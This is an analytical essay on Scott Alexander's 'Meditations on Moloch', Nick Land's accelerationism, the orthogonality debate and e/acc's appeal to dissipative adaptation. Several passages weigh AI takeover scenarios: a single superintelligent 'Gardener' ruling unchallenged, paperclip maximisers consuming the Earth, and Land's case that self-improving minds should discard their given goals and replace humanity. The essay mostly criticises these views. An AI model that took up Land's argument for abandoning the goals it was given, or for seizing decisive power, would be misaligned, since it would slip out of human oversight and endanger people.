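# Accelerationist answers to "Meditations on Moloch": Nick Land, effective accelerationism and the case for competition

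## What is Moloch, and why did Scott Alexander criticise Nick Land?

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who blogs under that pen name, posted the long essay *Meditations on Moloch* on his site Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. He took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which the ancient god, to whom worshippers burned their children, stands for whatever makes modern civilisation cruel. Alexander uses it to mean competition that no participant can stop, and that makes everyone give up something they value and leaves no one better off. He deliberately personifies this process to stress how little it resembles a person with a plan.

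Part of the essay attacks Nick Land, a British philosopher who sides with the process. Land is the best-known theorist of accelerationism, the view that people should speed up the joint growth of technology and capitalism instead of trying to restrain it. Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* says he has become an almost mythic figure in Silicon Valley, and the investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint" of his own thinking. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that gave the view a more hopeful form, appeared only in 2022.

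*Xenosystems by Nick Land*, Passage Publishing's selection from Land's blog of that name, dates the project to 2013 and calls it the founding text of neoreaction, a small online movement hostile to liberal democracy. MacDougald's *The Darkness Before the Right* describes the movement's political aim, so far as it had one, as breaking up the United States into competing authoritarian statelets modelled on Singapore. In *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?*, Alexander recalls a would-be conservatism for edgy young people that proposed rule by a king, then lost its audience to the alt-right. Land's writing about natural law, which he called Gnon, prompted a post by Warg Franklin, another neoreactionary blogger, and a writer called Hurlock answered Franklin. Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" replies to all three.

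### The multipolar trap

Alexander uses an imaginary country to explain how a state of affairs can persist even though everyone hates it. The country has two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one. Everyone could safely stop together, but each person keeps obeying because they expect the others to obey and to kill anyone who stops alone.

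He calls such a situation a multipolar trap, in which many competitors each follow their own incentives to a result they all dislike. The country of shocks doesn't change, but most of his cases get worse with time. He illustrates these with an island of rats. The first rats find more food than they can eat, live long lives and compose great works of art. Each has a dozen children. Within a few generations the island holds ten thousand rats, the most it can feed, and from then on some of each generation starve.

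Now one sect of rats gives up art and spends the time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, and this advantage compounds until, after enough generations, no rat on the island makes art. Any sect that tries to revive it dies out. Likewise, a sect that limits itself to two children per couple is crowded out by the descendants of sects that don't. A sect that gains an advantage from cannibalism spreads. Rat scientists may warn that the nuts are running out, but the rats who eat less lose ground to those who carry on eating. Eventually the nuts do run out, most of the rats die, and the survivors start the cycle of boom and bust again.

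Alexander draws a general rule from this. In a competition for some X, competitors get a chance to sacrifice another value for more X. Those who take it prosper, and the rest copy them or vanish. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the value is gone. He finds this pattern in sweatshops whose owners would raise wages if their rivals did, in couples who take second jobs to bid against other couples doing the same for houses near good schools, in arms races and in cancer. It is also why he thinks "capitalists are greedy" is a poor summary of what goes wrong in markets, since a kind owner in a sufficiently cutthroat trade goes bankrupt and someone else takes over the customers.

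The rats are a pure case, and Alexander concedes that real evolution is less Malthusian. He also describes a milder trap, in which competition is too weak to kill anybody but still prevents improvement. For example, scientists keep using poor statistics because the first to switch would publish duller results. He probably overstates how stuck people are, because scientists, unlike starving rats, can improve their situation gradually. A scientist can praise colleagues whose methods are slightly stricter than average while losing almost nothing herself, and if enough others do the same, the average rises without everyone having to switch at once.

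### Four brakes, and what technology does to them

People still make art, so something must be holding the process back. Alexander names four restraints and argues that technical progress weakens each.

The first restraint on competition is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the creatures that find it have plenty to eat until their numbers catch up with the food. Alexander thinks modern humanity is living in a similar surplus, an idea he shares with the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present the "dream time". During a surplus, people can spend resources on music or philosophy without being displaced by competitors who don't. The surplus lasts only as long as population grows more slowly than wealth. Humans take nine months to make a baby and many years to raise it, but a digital mind could copy itself as fast as someone could supply hardware.

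That slowness is an example of the second brake, physical limits. Alexander's grimmer example is a slaveholder who wants to cut his slaves' food and sleep but finds that exhausted slaves produce less. He cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveholders often paid wages and sold slaves their freedom, not out of conscience but because this was more profitable than whipping them. Tracking devices and drugs that replace sleep would make harsher treatment profitable, and a robot that needs neither food nor rest would remove the limit.

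Third, some competitions happen to serve human values, because competitors win by satisfying people. An Ethiopian coffee plantation has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer terms that Ethiopians will accept. Alexander regards this arrangement as one of civilisation's greatest advances, but also as fragile. Profit stops depending on customers' health if growers find a pesticide that sickens customers without their knowing, and it stops depending on workers' welfare if five workers compete for each job. A machine that picks coffee better and more cheaply removes the need for workers altogether. If this happened in every job, people would have nothing to sell and then no money to buy with, so businesses could no longer profit by serving them.

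Democracy has the same weakness, since what wins votes can differ from what is good for voters. Alexander also gives the example of the Quiverfull movement, Christians who have as many children as they can. They reckoned that if they began as 2 per cent of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would be about half of it in three generations. Their numbers would quadruple each generation, from 2 to 128, while the rest of the population stayed at 98, making them 57 per cent of the total. But by the movement's own account, 80 per cent of very religious children leave the church as adults. At that rate only 1.6 of the eight stay, too few to replace their parents, and the group shrinks. Alexander is relieved by this and then uneasy, because the movement lost to more attractive ideas. Ideas spread by being catchy, whether or not they are true, and better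 persuasion techniques widen the gap between what spreads and what is true.

The last brake is coordination, which means agreements and some way of enforcing them. Governments, guilds, religions and students who shun cheats all supply it. Alexander admits that technology helps people coordinate, because they can find each other and organise online, but it also produces ways of trading that no authority can trace or stop. A machine far more intelligent than people would hold more than half of all available force, so agreements among everyone else would have little effect.

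Governments fall into these traps too, because the people who run them compete for office and donations. Alexander therefore offers a partial defence of monarchy, his most disputed aside. He writes that a monarch has already won every competition, so pressure from rivals doesn't affect his choices. Few actual monarchs fit this description, because a king needs generals and officials to carry out his orders, and must keep rewarding their loyalty or lose his throne to someone who will. Alexander grants that a ruler free of all pressure might be Stalin, and leaves the trade-off between tyranny and disorder unsettled.

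If all four brakes fail, Alexander sees two possible endings. One, feared by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips or something equally pointless. The other, which Hanson describes but does not consider a nightmare, is a crowded economy of emulated human minds that copy and edit themselves to stay competitive. Some might even give up consciousness if they could compete better without it. Alexander does not estimate how quickly any of this would happen, so his argument is much stronger support for the claim that technology loosens these brakes than for any date when they would fail.

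### Gnon, and the "Gotcha" reply

Land calls the power behind all this Gnon, a reversed abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God" that means impersonal natural law. The name is deliberately vague, and believers and atheists can both use it. *A Brief Magical Ritual to Neuter the Alt-Right* (2016), a mocking post from Eruditorum Press, cites Land's admission that it is a stand-in, chosen to avoid a tedious debate over what exactly it stands for.

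According to Alexander, Land wants people to conform to Gnon. Land thinks societies defy natural law when they feed those who could not survive alone, support the poor in ways that encourage what he considers the wrong people to have children, or let their culture decay. He argues that these choices still have consequences, and that societies that ignore them for too long decline and fall. Land links Gnon with Rudyard Kipling's poem *The Gods of the Copybook Headings*, whose gods are the stern proverbs that schoolchildren once copied out, such as "If you don't work you die."

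Alexander notices that the poem's title can be made into the acronym GotCHa, and builds his reply on that joke. He answers that people die whether or not they work, and that everything brings death, not only sin. His serious point is that obedience offers no lasting protection. Fitness may help a person or a society survive a little longer than the neighbours, though even that is uncertain, and the process will favour something different as soon as conditions change.

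Alexander then turns to H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In one, a priest called Barzai the Wise climbs a mountain to join the festival of the gods of Earth, whom a skilled magician can sometimes outwit. He instead meets the far worse Outer Gods, who drag him into the abyss. Alexander thinks that taking natural law for a strict but fair schoolmaster is as big a mistake as Barzai's. According to a popular internet joke, those who help to free the sea monster Cthulhu will be rewarded by being eaten first, but Alexander points out that in Lovecraft's original they don't get even that. He thinks somebody should suggest leaving Cthulhu where he is, and complains that Land wholly favours letting the monster out and is annoyed that it is taking so long.

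The "Gotcha" reply works against anyone who obeys Gnon in order to be safe. It is much weaker against Land, who does not promise that humans will survive. Alexander and Land disagree about whether whatever replaces us would be worth having. Alexander says Land got 99.9 per cent of the way to a true picture of the future but missed the final step, the orthogonality thesis.

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A mind could be brilliant and care only about paperclips. If so, a contest that selects for intelligence gives no assurance that the winner will value anything good, and supporting intelligence for its own sake means supporting minds whose goals could be almost anything. If the thesis is false, cleverer successors might also have better aims than ours. "Meditations on Moloch"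 relies on the thesis without defending it. Land rejects the thesis rather than missing it, because he thinks that a mind capable of improving itself will not leave its goals unchanged.

### The walled garden and spontaneous order

Warg Franklin's post, *Capturing Gnon*, is the neoreactionary text that Alexander likes best. He says he may agree with Franklin more than he has ever agreed with anyone about anything. Franklin divides Gnon into four "horsemen": capitalism, war, evolution and memetics (the spread of ideas by their catchiness). These are more or less the forces Alexander describes, and Franklin also wants to master them. Franklin fears that meaningless technical progress will consume the cosmos. He proposes a society that contains these forces and governs itself by deliberate design, with a "rational theocracy" and a "conservative patriarchy" in place of open contests over belief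 and family life.

Alexander calls this the strongest argument for authoritarianism he can see. He also grants the traditions some merit, since customs that have lasted must have helped some society to survive. But a custom can help a society survive without being good for its members. Similarly, evolution produced wasps that lay their eggs in paralysed caterpillars, which the young then eat alive. Even if patriarchy did make societies stronger, it could still harm women.

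Alexander's main objection is that a walled garden, a society shut off from outside competition, cannot stay shut off. Suppose it keeps out dangerous ideas, makes its markets serve people and bans research into bioweapons and strong AI, while outsiders do none of this. Sooner or later it will face their armies, their cheaper goods, their diseases or a catastrophe they cause. It can then lose, join the competition, or devote more and more of its resources to keeping outsiders out. Its rulers will not even get the kind of theocracy they wanted, because each new rival narrows their choices.

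This argument repeats the rat island example with states in place of rats, and it also assumes intense competition. Rich countries today keep many rules that put them at some disadvantage, and their neighbours have not destroyed them for it. Alexander could answer that these countries are still living on the surplus he compares to a whale carcass. His case against Franklin therefore depends on the earlier claim that this surplus will end.

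Hurlock had attacked Franklin from the opposite side, in *On Capturing Gnon and Naive Rationalism*. He saw the wish to capture Gnon as a transhumanist's wish to rule the universe. He trusted spontaneous order, the idea that good institutions grow out of countless dealings between people without anyone planning them, and held that submitting to Gnon makes people free. Alexander calls this craven. He thinks the process is blind, that whatever it has given us was an unlikely by-product, and that it may just as easily destroy us next. He accepts the charge of transhumanism and would like humans, or something that respects humans, to rule the universe.

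### The Gardener

A garden is vulnerable to what lies outside it, so Alexander wants one that covers the entire universe, run by what he calls a Gardener, a single power that ends destructive competition and protects human values. No human ruler could do this, so he takes his candidate from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Bostrom's account, once people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still. This might happen so quickly that one system gets far ahead of every rival and can stop any other from catching up. If that system shares human values, it can protect them permanently.

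The proposal depends on two conditions. First, one system has to get far ahead of the others. Alexander says that if several made the leap together, we would be "super-doomed". Second, its makers have to give it the right values, because a Gardener with the wrong ones is the paperclip machine. Alexander does not explain how to do this, but he urges readers to support the people working on it. He also does not return to his worry about Stalin, which a ruler that nobody can ever remove would seem to revive in its worst form. He answers Hurlock's charge of hubris by saying that the real presumption is expecting blind forces to care about us or to keep a bargain.

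Some people would welcome a higher intelligence in our place even if it wiped us out, because they think we would matter as little beside it as ants do beside us. Alexander answers them with a proposal borrowed from Bostrom. Even if such a being's flourishing matters more than ours, it could take almost the whole accessible universe and leave one galaxy to humans, who could build civilisations there lasting billions of years. The greater good would lose almost nothing, so on this argument anyone who rejects the compromise is no longer weighing goods against each other and simply wants humans gone.

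But Alexander adds that competitors cannot settle even for a "99.99999% victory". Rats filling an island do not set aside a corner for the few that still make art, because any rat that stayed out of it would leave food for one that did not. Cancer cells do not spare the lungs, even though the body needs oxygen. Bostrom's reserve needs an owner secure enough to leave something unused, and on Alexander's account no competitor is ever that secure. If he is right, people who like the idea of a higher intelligence but would let humans keep their one galaxy have a reason to want the race to end before that intelligence arrives.

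## Why does Nick Land side with competition?

Land accepts much of Alexander's picture of competition, but he does not want anyone to end it. He has worked on the relationship between capitalism and artificial intelligence for some three decades. In the 1990s, as Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) recounts, he led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick. He never set out his whole case in one place, but the blog posts in Land's *Xenosystems* add up to an argument in five steps:

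1. Selection, which works by killing, produced everything of value.
2. Whatever escapes selection decays.
3. In modern economies means have turned into ends, so capital and intelligence now grow for their own sake.
4. Every final goal in nature began as an instrumental goal, something wanted because it helps with nearly any other goal, such as resources or self-preservation.
5. A mind that improves itself without outside constraint will beat a mind with fixed aims.

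### Value "built in Hell"

The claims about selection come from "Hell-Baked", a 2015 post in which Land accepts the label of Social Darwinist. By this he means that Darwinian processes have no limits that matter to us, so no part of a human being can judge evolution from outside it. He concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He describes mercy as only a pause in the killing, and argues that whatever the pause protects, whether a gene, a person or a culture, begins to degenerate.

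Land applies this to politics. He thinks cities attract clever people and then keep them too busy to have children. He borrows the economic historian Gregory Clark's idea that selection for ability means constant downward mobility, in which the children of the successful sink and displace those below them. He rejects white nationalism as populism, but treats claims about inherited differences between races as science. He also abhors democracy. According to Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he sees politics since the Enlightenment as one long transfer of resources from productive people to unproductive ones. He would replace the vote with "exit", the option of leaving one state for a rival.

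Selection built eyes and brains, but it also built tapeworms, and on Alexander's island it eliminates the rats' art. The way something began also doesn't determine what keeps it going. Fleming discovered penicillin because mould had contaminated a dish, but manufacturers don't rely on accidental contamination to make it.

Land's own account of science suggests that selection does not require killing. He admires experiments because they eliminate bad theories, as a battlefield eliminates the weak, but the theorists survive. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who reviewed Land's book in 2024, extends this argument to government. Land favours a world of many states, run like companies, in which bad institutions fail and good ones spread. Taylor asks why one government could not become so good at testing institutions internally that nobody gained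 by leaving. Such a government would resemble Alexander's Gardener while still using the selection Land admires.

The claim about decay has a different problem. If Darwinian processes have no limits, welfare states are subject to them too. By Darwin's measure, a poor couple who raise six children with the state's help have done better than a childless banker. Land can call this decay only by using another standard, intelligence, which does not come from natural selection.

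### Means that become ends

Land looks for that standard in the modern economy. People once made money to buy things and developed their intelligence to survive. Now firms pursue profit without limit, and some people cultivate intelligence for its own sake. Michael Anissimov, another neoreactionary, had written that the economy must serve something beyond itself. Land replied that modernity consists of the opposite, since tools come to dominate the societies that adopted them. He is contemptuous of anyone who wants to reverse this, and writes that "the organization of society to meet human needs is a degraded perversion".

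Land also denies that anyone could keep the technology without the competition. In his 2017 essay *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he discusses Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who proposed an anti-capitalist accelerationism in 2013. He calls their distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration "wholly artificial", and holds that capital revolutionises itself more thoroughly than any outside revolution could.

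Something like this reversal does happen. A firm that pays out its profits can lose ground to one that reinvests them, so reinvestment spreads whether or not anyone thinks it worthwhile. But competition explains this without capital having any purposes of its own. Epoch Magazine objects that Land treats a historical tendency as a principle of being and capital as an agent. The objection matters because Land needs growth to be an end, and a pattern that persists because firms that break it go bankrupt isn't anyone's end. Alexander would say that competition traps these firms.

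### The Gandhi pill

In a stock example from AI theory, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want people murdered and knows the pill would lead him to murder them. AI theorists conclude that an agent normally has reason to protect its present goals, whatever they are.

In "Will-to-Think" (2014), Land says this example hinders thought, and he changes the pill. His version makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may change what he wants, perhaps radically. Gandhi cannot predict the changes, because only someone who has taken the pill could follow the reasoning behind them. Land calls the desire to take it the will-to-think, the drive to become more intelligent even if one's present values change as a result. He asks whether there is anything we trust above intelligence as a guide to doing right. He says that answering yes is self-contradictory,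 because we must rely on thought even to consider the question. He adds that those who refuse to think will lose to those who are willing to.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the forum LessWrong, replied that Gandhi has more than two options. Gandhi could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could first study metaethics, the theory of what values are, to understand better what "subverting" them would mean. Or he could work out which methods of thinking tend to reach correct philosophical conclusions, and only then apply them to his own values.

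Taylor, who says she would take the pill, answered that studying metaethics will change Gandhi's values anyway. Dai disagreed, pointing out that some people study metaethics, decide there are no moral facts, and keep their values. He thinks these people are overconfident, but their example shows that nobody yet knows whether correct thinking must change a person's values.

Another of Land's defenders on the forum ranked a thermostat, a mosquito, a rat, a chimpanzee and a human in ascending order. He argued that curiosity and the desire for complexity grow along this sequence, so they should keep growing beyond us, and that we are lucky our early ancestors didn't refuse the pill. But natural selection shaped every animal in the sequence, and they share much of their ancestry, so they are weak evidence about minds that people design. Our gratitude isn't much evidence either, because a paperclip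 machine would also be glad that its makers had not stopped.

Land also doesn't distinguish between two ways the pill could change Gandhi's mind. If Gandhi changed his mind because he understood something new, he would have a reason to trust the change. If the pill altered his desires as a side effect, as a head injury can, greater intelligence would only make him better at pursuing whatever he now happened to want. Land needs to show that the changes come from understanding, but he assumes it.

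### Do cleverer minds want the same things?

Alexander's reply to Land rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Land attacks. "Against Orthogonality" (2013) starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently, because these things help with nearly any task. Land thinks there are no other real purposes. He writes that nature has never generated a final value "except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", meaning that final values began as useful drives and outgrew their use. In "Stupid Monsters" (2014), he adds that a highly intelligent mind must work on itself, so it would examine its goals as well as its methods, and he doubts that it would go on making paperclips.

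Land's history of goals is roughly right, but it weakens his argument. People like sugar because ripe fruit kept their ancestors alive, and now they eat sweets that shorten their lives. The same ancestral drives have produced monks, stamp collectors and marathon runners. Goals that began as means have since diverged, as a believer in orthogonality would expect. Land points out that evolution failed to make humans care about spreading their genes, and takes this as evidence that intelligent beings outgrow the goals their makers gave them. Yudkowsky uses the same fact to argue that people will struggle to give an AI the goals they intend. Both can be right even if the minds that outgrow their original goals have no new goals in common.

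Omohundro's drives do not close this gap. A machine whose goal is paperclips and one whose goal is human flourishing would both need energy and computers, but for different purposes. Taylor thinks the two would behave the same way for perhaps millions of years. Both would turn most of the Earth into computing hardware, harvest the Sun and send probes across the galaxy, and they would differ only in what the probes finally built. If she is right, the machines' original goals would affect only that last stage, and people alive today would have to survive the earlier stages whichever machine was built.

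A machine that examines its own goals needs a standard to judge them by. If its goal is to make paperclips, and it decides whether to keep that goal by comparing how many paperclips each choice would produce, it will keep the goal.

Land's remaining claim is that unconstrained minds outcompete minds with fixed goals. A mind with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, need not grow more slowly, because it can put everything into growth and postpone the goal until no rivals remain. Its one handicap is that each time it redesigns itself, it has to check that the new version still has the same goal. A rival indifferent to its own future goals can skip this check. Nobody knows how large the handicap would be. It could decide a close race, but a mind with a long lead could still win, and Alexander's Gardener needs such a lead anyway.

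### Taylor's middle position

Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) rejects both Land's view and strict orthogonality. The weak version of orthogonality, which Alexander relies on, is only a claim about which minds are possible. The strong version, which Taylor takes from Yudkowsky, says that an intelligent agent pursuing a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of computing how to pursue it. Land never defines the "diagonal" he describes between intelligence and goals, so Taylor defines it as a tendency for final goals to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She thinks goals are instead oblique, meaning that they shift as a mind becomes more intelligent but don't all end up in the same place.

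She argues against convergence on the grounds that the standard theory of rational choice requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other, but doesn't specify what they should be for. A machine devoted to paperclips and one devoted to staples could both fully meet that requirement.

Taylor argues against strong orthogonality on the grounds that perfect consistency takes more computing power than any limited mind has. More intelligent minds therefore tend to have more consistent preferences, so intelligence and goals are not independent. Goals also depend on a mind's picture of the world, which changes as it learns. For example, someone who aims to save souls and then stops believing in souls has to decide what that aim now means. Taylor has looked for a general method of translating old goals into a new picture of the world, but has found none that satisfies her.

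She also doubts that minds divide neatly into beliefs, which change with learning, and values, which stay fixed. She gives a small proof that a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of rain is one in three. To her, carrying an umbrella is worth 6 if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 3 if it doesn't. Weighted by the chances, the umbrella scores 2⅔ and leaving it scores 2. Her brother thinks the chance of rain is one in two, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain. For him the umbrella scores 2 and leaving it scores 1.5. Each of his scores is three quarters of hers, and this would hold for any other options, so the two will always choose alike and nobody could tell from their behaviour which beliefs and values each of them has.

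Taylor rightly considers this one of her weaker arguments. An engineer who had built a machine with its goals stored separately could look inside and see them. She replies that simple designs of this kind tend to go wrong at scale, because some process inside the system develops its own goals and takes over. One commenter was confident that designers could build defences against that. The argument is stronger for humans, whose values plainly change as they talk and reflect.

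The practical implications are less clear, and Dai and Taylor disagree about them. Dai told Taylor that AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals people intend, matters as much as ever as long as superintelligences can end up with different values and only some of those resemble ours. Taylor thinks existing human values cannot pass intact into a superintelligence, so people have less influence over the result than Dai supposes. She would rather think about modest gains in intelligence in the near term. But she accepts that the stakes could be enormous even if obliqueness is true. Her view therefore gives Land little support, because if the outcome depends partly on a mind's starting point, it matters who builds it and how.

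### When coordination is the trap

Some of Land's more sympathetic readers attack Alexander's alternative instead of defending Land's. In the essay *Rat King 1518*, insurrealist asks how cleanly anyone could separate Moloch from humans. The traps arise from people's own interests, and those people include murderers and addicts as well as artists. Their values contradict each other, so someone must decide which values count as human and who stays outside the garden.

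Alexander has a partial answer. In his imagined country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks, people don't need better characters, only a way to stop together. Fishing quotas likewise save a fishery without making anyone less greedy. But a Gardener would have to settle all such conflicts at once and permanently, and it is hard to say whose values it would serve.

The essay's more original worry is that coordination might succeed and still be bad for those who coordinate. It takes the term "wise exploitation" from Thomas Friedrich's discussion of leafcutter ants, which bring leaves to the fungus they farm and eat parts of it. Friedrich concludes that the ants exploit the fungus, but carefully enough to keep it alive, whereas biologists usually call the relationship mutually beneficial. He points out that the fungus lives only in the nests, shows almost no sign of sexual reproduction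 and depends on young queens to carry it to new nests. It is so weak that another fungus easily overgrows it, and the ants have to protect it with antibiotics. insurrealist imagines a human version, a system that grows richer as a whole while exploiting every member, and whose members consent because it has shaped their education and values.

The ants are an imperfect model for this because they collect the surplus from their fungus, whereas if every member of a human system loses, it is hard to say who gains. The comparison fits a Gardener better, because a single power with no rivals could farm its subjects as the ants farm their fungus, and the subjects might never object. This danger is different from Moloch, and ending competition would not prevent it.

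But insurrealist does not side with Land in the end. The essay credits Land with a clever way around orthogonality, which is to look at the available moves and adopt whatever purpose keeps the most options open, rather than start from values. But it adds that this is also the most powerful method available to any runaway process, including Moloch. Not every species exhausts its food supply, so insurrealist hopes that people can learn to restrain Moloch even if they can't get rid of it.

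### Winning, creating value and taking sides

Land does not clearly separate three claims: that competition wins, that it creates value, and that we should side with it. The argument about unconstrained minds supports only the first claim. "Hell-Baked" gives some support to the second. The arguments about means becoming ends and about the origin of goals are used to discredit any outside standard by which someone might object to competition. Even if all these arguments worked, they would not by themselves give anyone a reason to side with competition, because a person can accept that it will win and still resist it.

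Land gets that reason by adding that intelligence is good in itself. In another post, he writes that more of it is simply better than less, and that if even a confused struggle towards it weren't good, we might as well give up. Many people value intelligence, but usually along with kindness, pleasure and their children, and Land gives them no reason to stop valuing the rest. His appeal to victory can't supply one. *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic by the philosopher Reza Negarestani in Triple Ampersand, criticises such positions for being immunised against reasons. The charge is fair where Land answers opponents of the will-to-think by asking who is going to win. He is then letting a fight settle the question, which someone who trusts thinking above everything should not do.

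In conversation Land sometimes disowns the advice. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê tells him that academics keep asking whether he is for accelerationism, but that this isn't really the point for a critical philosopher in Kant's tradition, and Land replies, "Totally." This is hard to reconcile with his posts or his other recent remarks. In *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona quotes him calling modern liberalism "a globalist, universalist, moralistic monster", and Land says he shares this contempt with the Russian nationalist philosopher Aleksandr Dugin.

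Vincent Lê, the philosopher who conducted that interview, wrote about Land in *The No-Human Future* (Aeon, June 2026). He contrasts two groups who call themselves accelerationists and thinks both are wrong. One wants to destroy the world and build a white ethnostate from what remains, and the other expects new technology to bring humanity close to paradise. Mind Matters' *There Is No Human Future, Dude… and That's Good!* (2026) sums up the outlook Lê finds in Land as an AI apocalypse that wipes out humanity. In his own posts, Land considers what to do about clever city-dwellers having too few children, and describes a "hard-core capitalist response", which is to convert the human species into robotic capital that makes itself more intelligent.

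## How does effective accelerationism turn competition into progress?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, keeps Land's confidence in competition and drops most of his gloom. It began in May 2022, when an anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced it in a post. The author later admitted that the post was a bit of a joke. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* names a second pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, and explains the label as a jab at effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and overlaps with people who worry about AI. Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, were among those who took an interest.

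In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. According to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), his company Extropic had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of chip for running AI models. Verdon and bayeslord set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points published on 10 July 2022.

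### From molecules to markets

The argument starts with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis that matter driven by an energy source tends to take on forms that absorb and dissipate that energy well. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can still do work) and turns more of it into entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle. They also think it explains why living things reproduce, since more organisms use up energy faster.

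On this account, intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale. It lets organisms notice patterns that help them get resources. Organisms then form what Verdon and bayeslord call meta-organisms, such as companies and states, which compete with each other. In a capitalist system, resources typically flow to the companies and states that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They therefore see capitalism as a form of intelligence, an idea that a footnote credits to Land. They want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding up this process towards an end point they call the technocapital singularity.

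The step about companies relies on an assumption that Alexander disputes. Resources go to useful companies when customers can tell what is useful and the company bears its own costs. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river also attracts capital, as would Alexander's coffee growers, who use a pesticide that customers can't detect.

### What the physics compares

England builds on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It covers systems in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, such as molecules in warm water, including systems that an outside force is driving. Take any path such a system might follow and compare it with the same path run backwards:

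P(path) / P(reverse path) = eˢ

Here s is the entropy produced along the path, in units of Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The two directions are equally likely if s is 0, but the path is about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse if s is 10. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with a billiard table. Friction turns the balls' motion into heat in the cloth, and nobody ever sees that heat set the balls rolling again.

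This compares a path with its own reverse and does not rank different futures by how much energy they use. Suppose a system can move to arrangement A, producing 10 units of entropy, or to arrangement B, producing 12. Their relative likelihood depends on both the entropy produced and the probability of returning from each arrangement. If the two returns are equally probable, B is e², or about seven, times as likely as A. If a return from A is 1,000 times as probable as a return from B, A is about 135 times as likely as B, even though it produces less entropy.

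England then compares outcomes of equal energy. Their relative probability depends on how much work the system absorbs on the way and how easily it could get back. If getting back is equally easy, outcomes reached by absorbing more work are more likely. The mechanism is plausible. A burst of energy carries the system over a barrier, the energy escapes as heat, and the system can't easily return. Some experiments fit this. For example, metal beads in oil under a high voltage arrange themselves into branches that carry current better.

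But the second factor is rarely equal, and nobody can calculate it for anything as complicated as a living cell. Marsh (2022), a retired physicist, warns in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, his introduction to this work, that a path can be favoured over its reverse without being favoured over other paths from the same starting point. He also cites a simulation of simple chemistry by Kachman, Owen and England himself, in which the system ended up in states that absorbed less work than earlier ones.

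In a 2015 paper quoted in a comment under the LessWrong essay, England warns that a driven process sometimes most probably ends in "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs a lot of energy, but only until it breaks. England concludes that we can't generally assume that dissipation increases over time, but Verdon and bayeslord need something very like that assumption.

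Even where the hypothesis holds, it is not specific to life. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which the "Notes" link to, predicts adaptation whether or not anything in the system can copy itself. England did study copying in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), where he calculated the least heat it can release. He derived this minimum from the tiny probability that two bacteria would turn back into one in the time a division takes. Faster growth and more durable parts both raise it. For *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, he put the minimum at roughly 85 units of heat for each peptide bond, the link that joins the building blocks of proteins. The bacterium releases about 220, and England was impressed that it wastes so little.

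So the calculation gives the minimum heat a cell must release to reproduce, and doesn't imply that releasing more would help it. England estimated that a short RNA molecule that doubles every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and that the reaction it uses supplies about 10. DNA lasts much longer, so copying it at the same speed would take at least 16, which the reaction can't provide. In this case RNA can reproduce at that speed because it has to release less heat than DNA.

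The LessWrong essay raises further objections at larger scales. Mercury takes in and gives off roughly as much solar energy as Earth, but it is lifeless. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so England's assumptions don't apply to it. Most of the entropy that matter has produced is in black holes, so a universe that favoured entropy would favour black holes. If a civilisation that used the entire output of the Milky Way prevented two black holes from merging, it would cancel over three trillion years of its own entropy production.

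### Fisher's theorem on the rat island

Verdon and bayeslord draw on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. As they put it, a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ in fitness. They infer that regulation slows progress by making everything more alike.

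Suppose half the rats on Alexander's island make art and have a fitness of 1.0, the other half don't and have a fitness of 1.2, and the young always take after their parents. Mean fitness is 1.10 and the variance is 0.01. In this simple case, the theorem implies that mean fitness rises in one generation by the variance divided by the mean, or about 0.009. Over the same generation, artists fall from 50 per cent of the population to 45.5 per cent, and after ten generations they are about 14 per cent. Mean fitness rises while the artists' share falls, so the theorem that e/acc cites for progress also describes Alexander's trap.

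Higher fitness doesn't make the rats better off, either. Once the island is full, it supports ten thousand rats whatever they do, so the average rat still leaves one surviving offspring.

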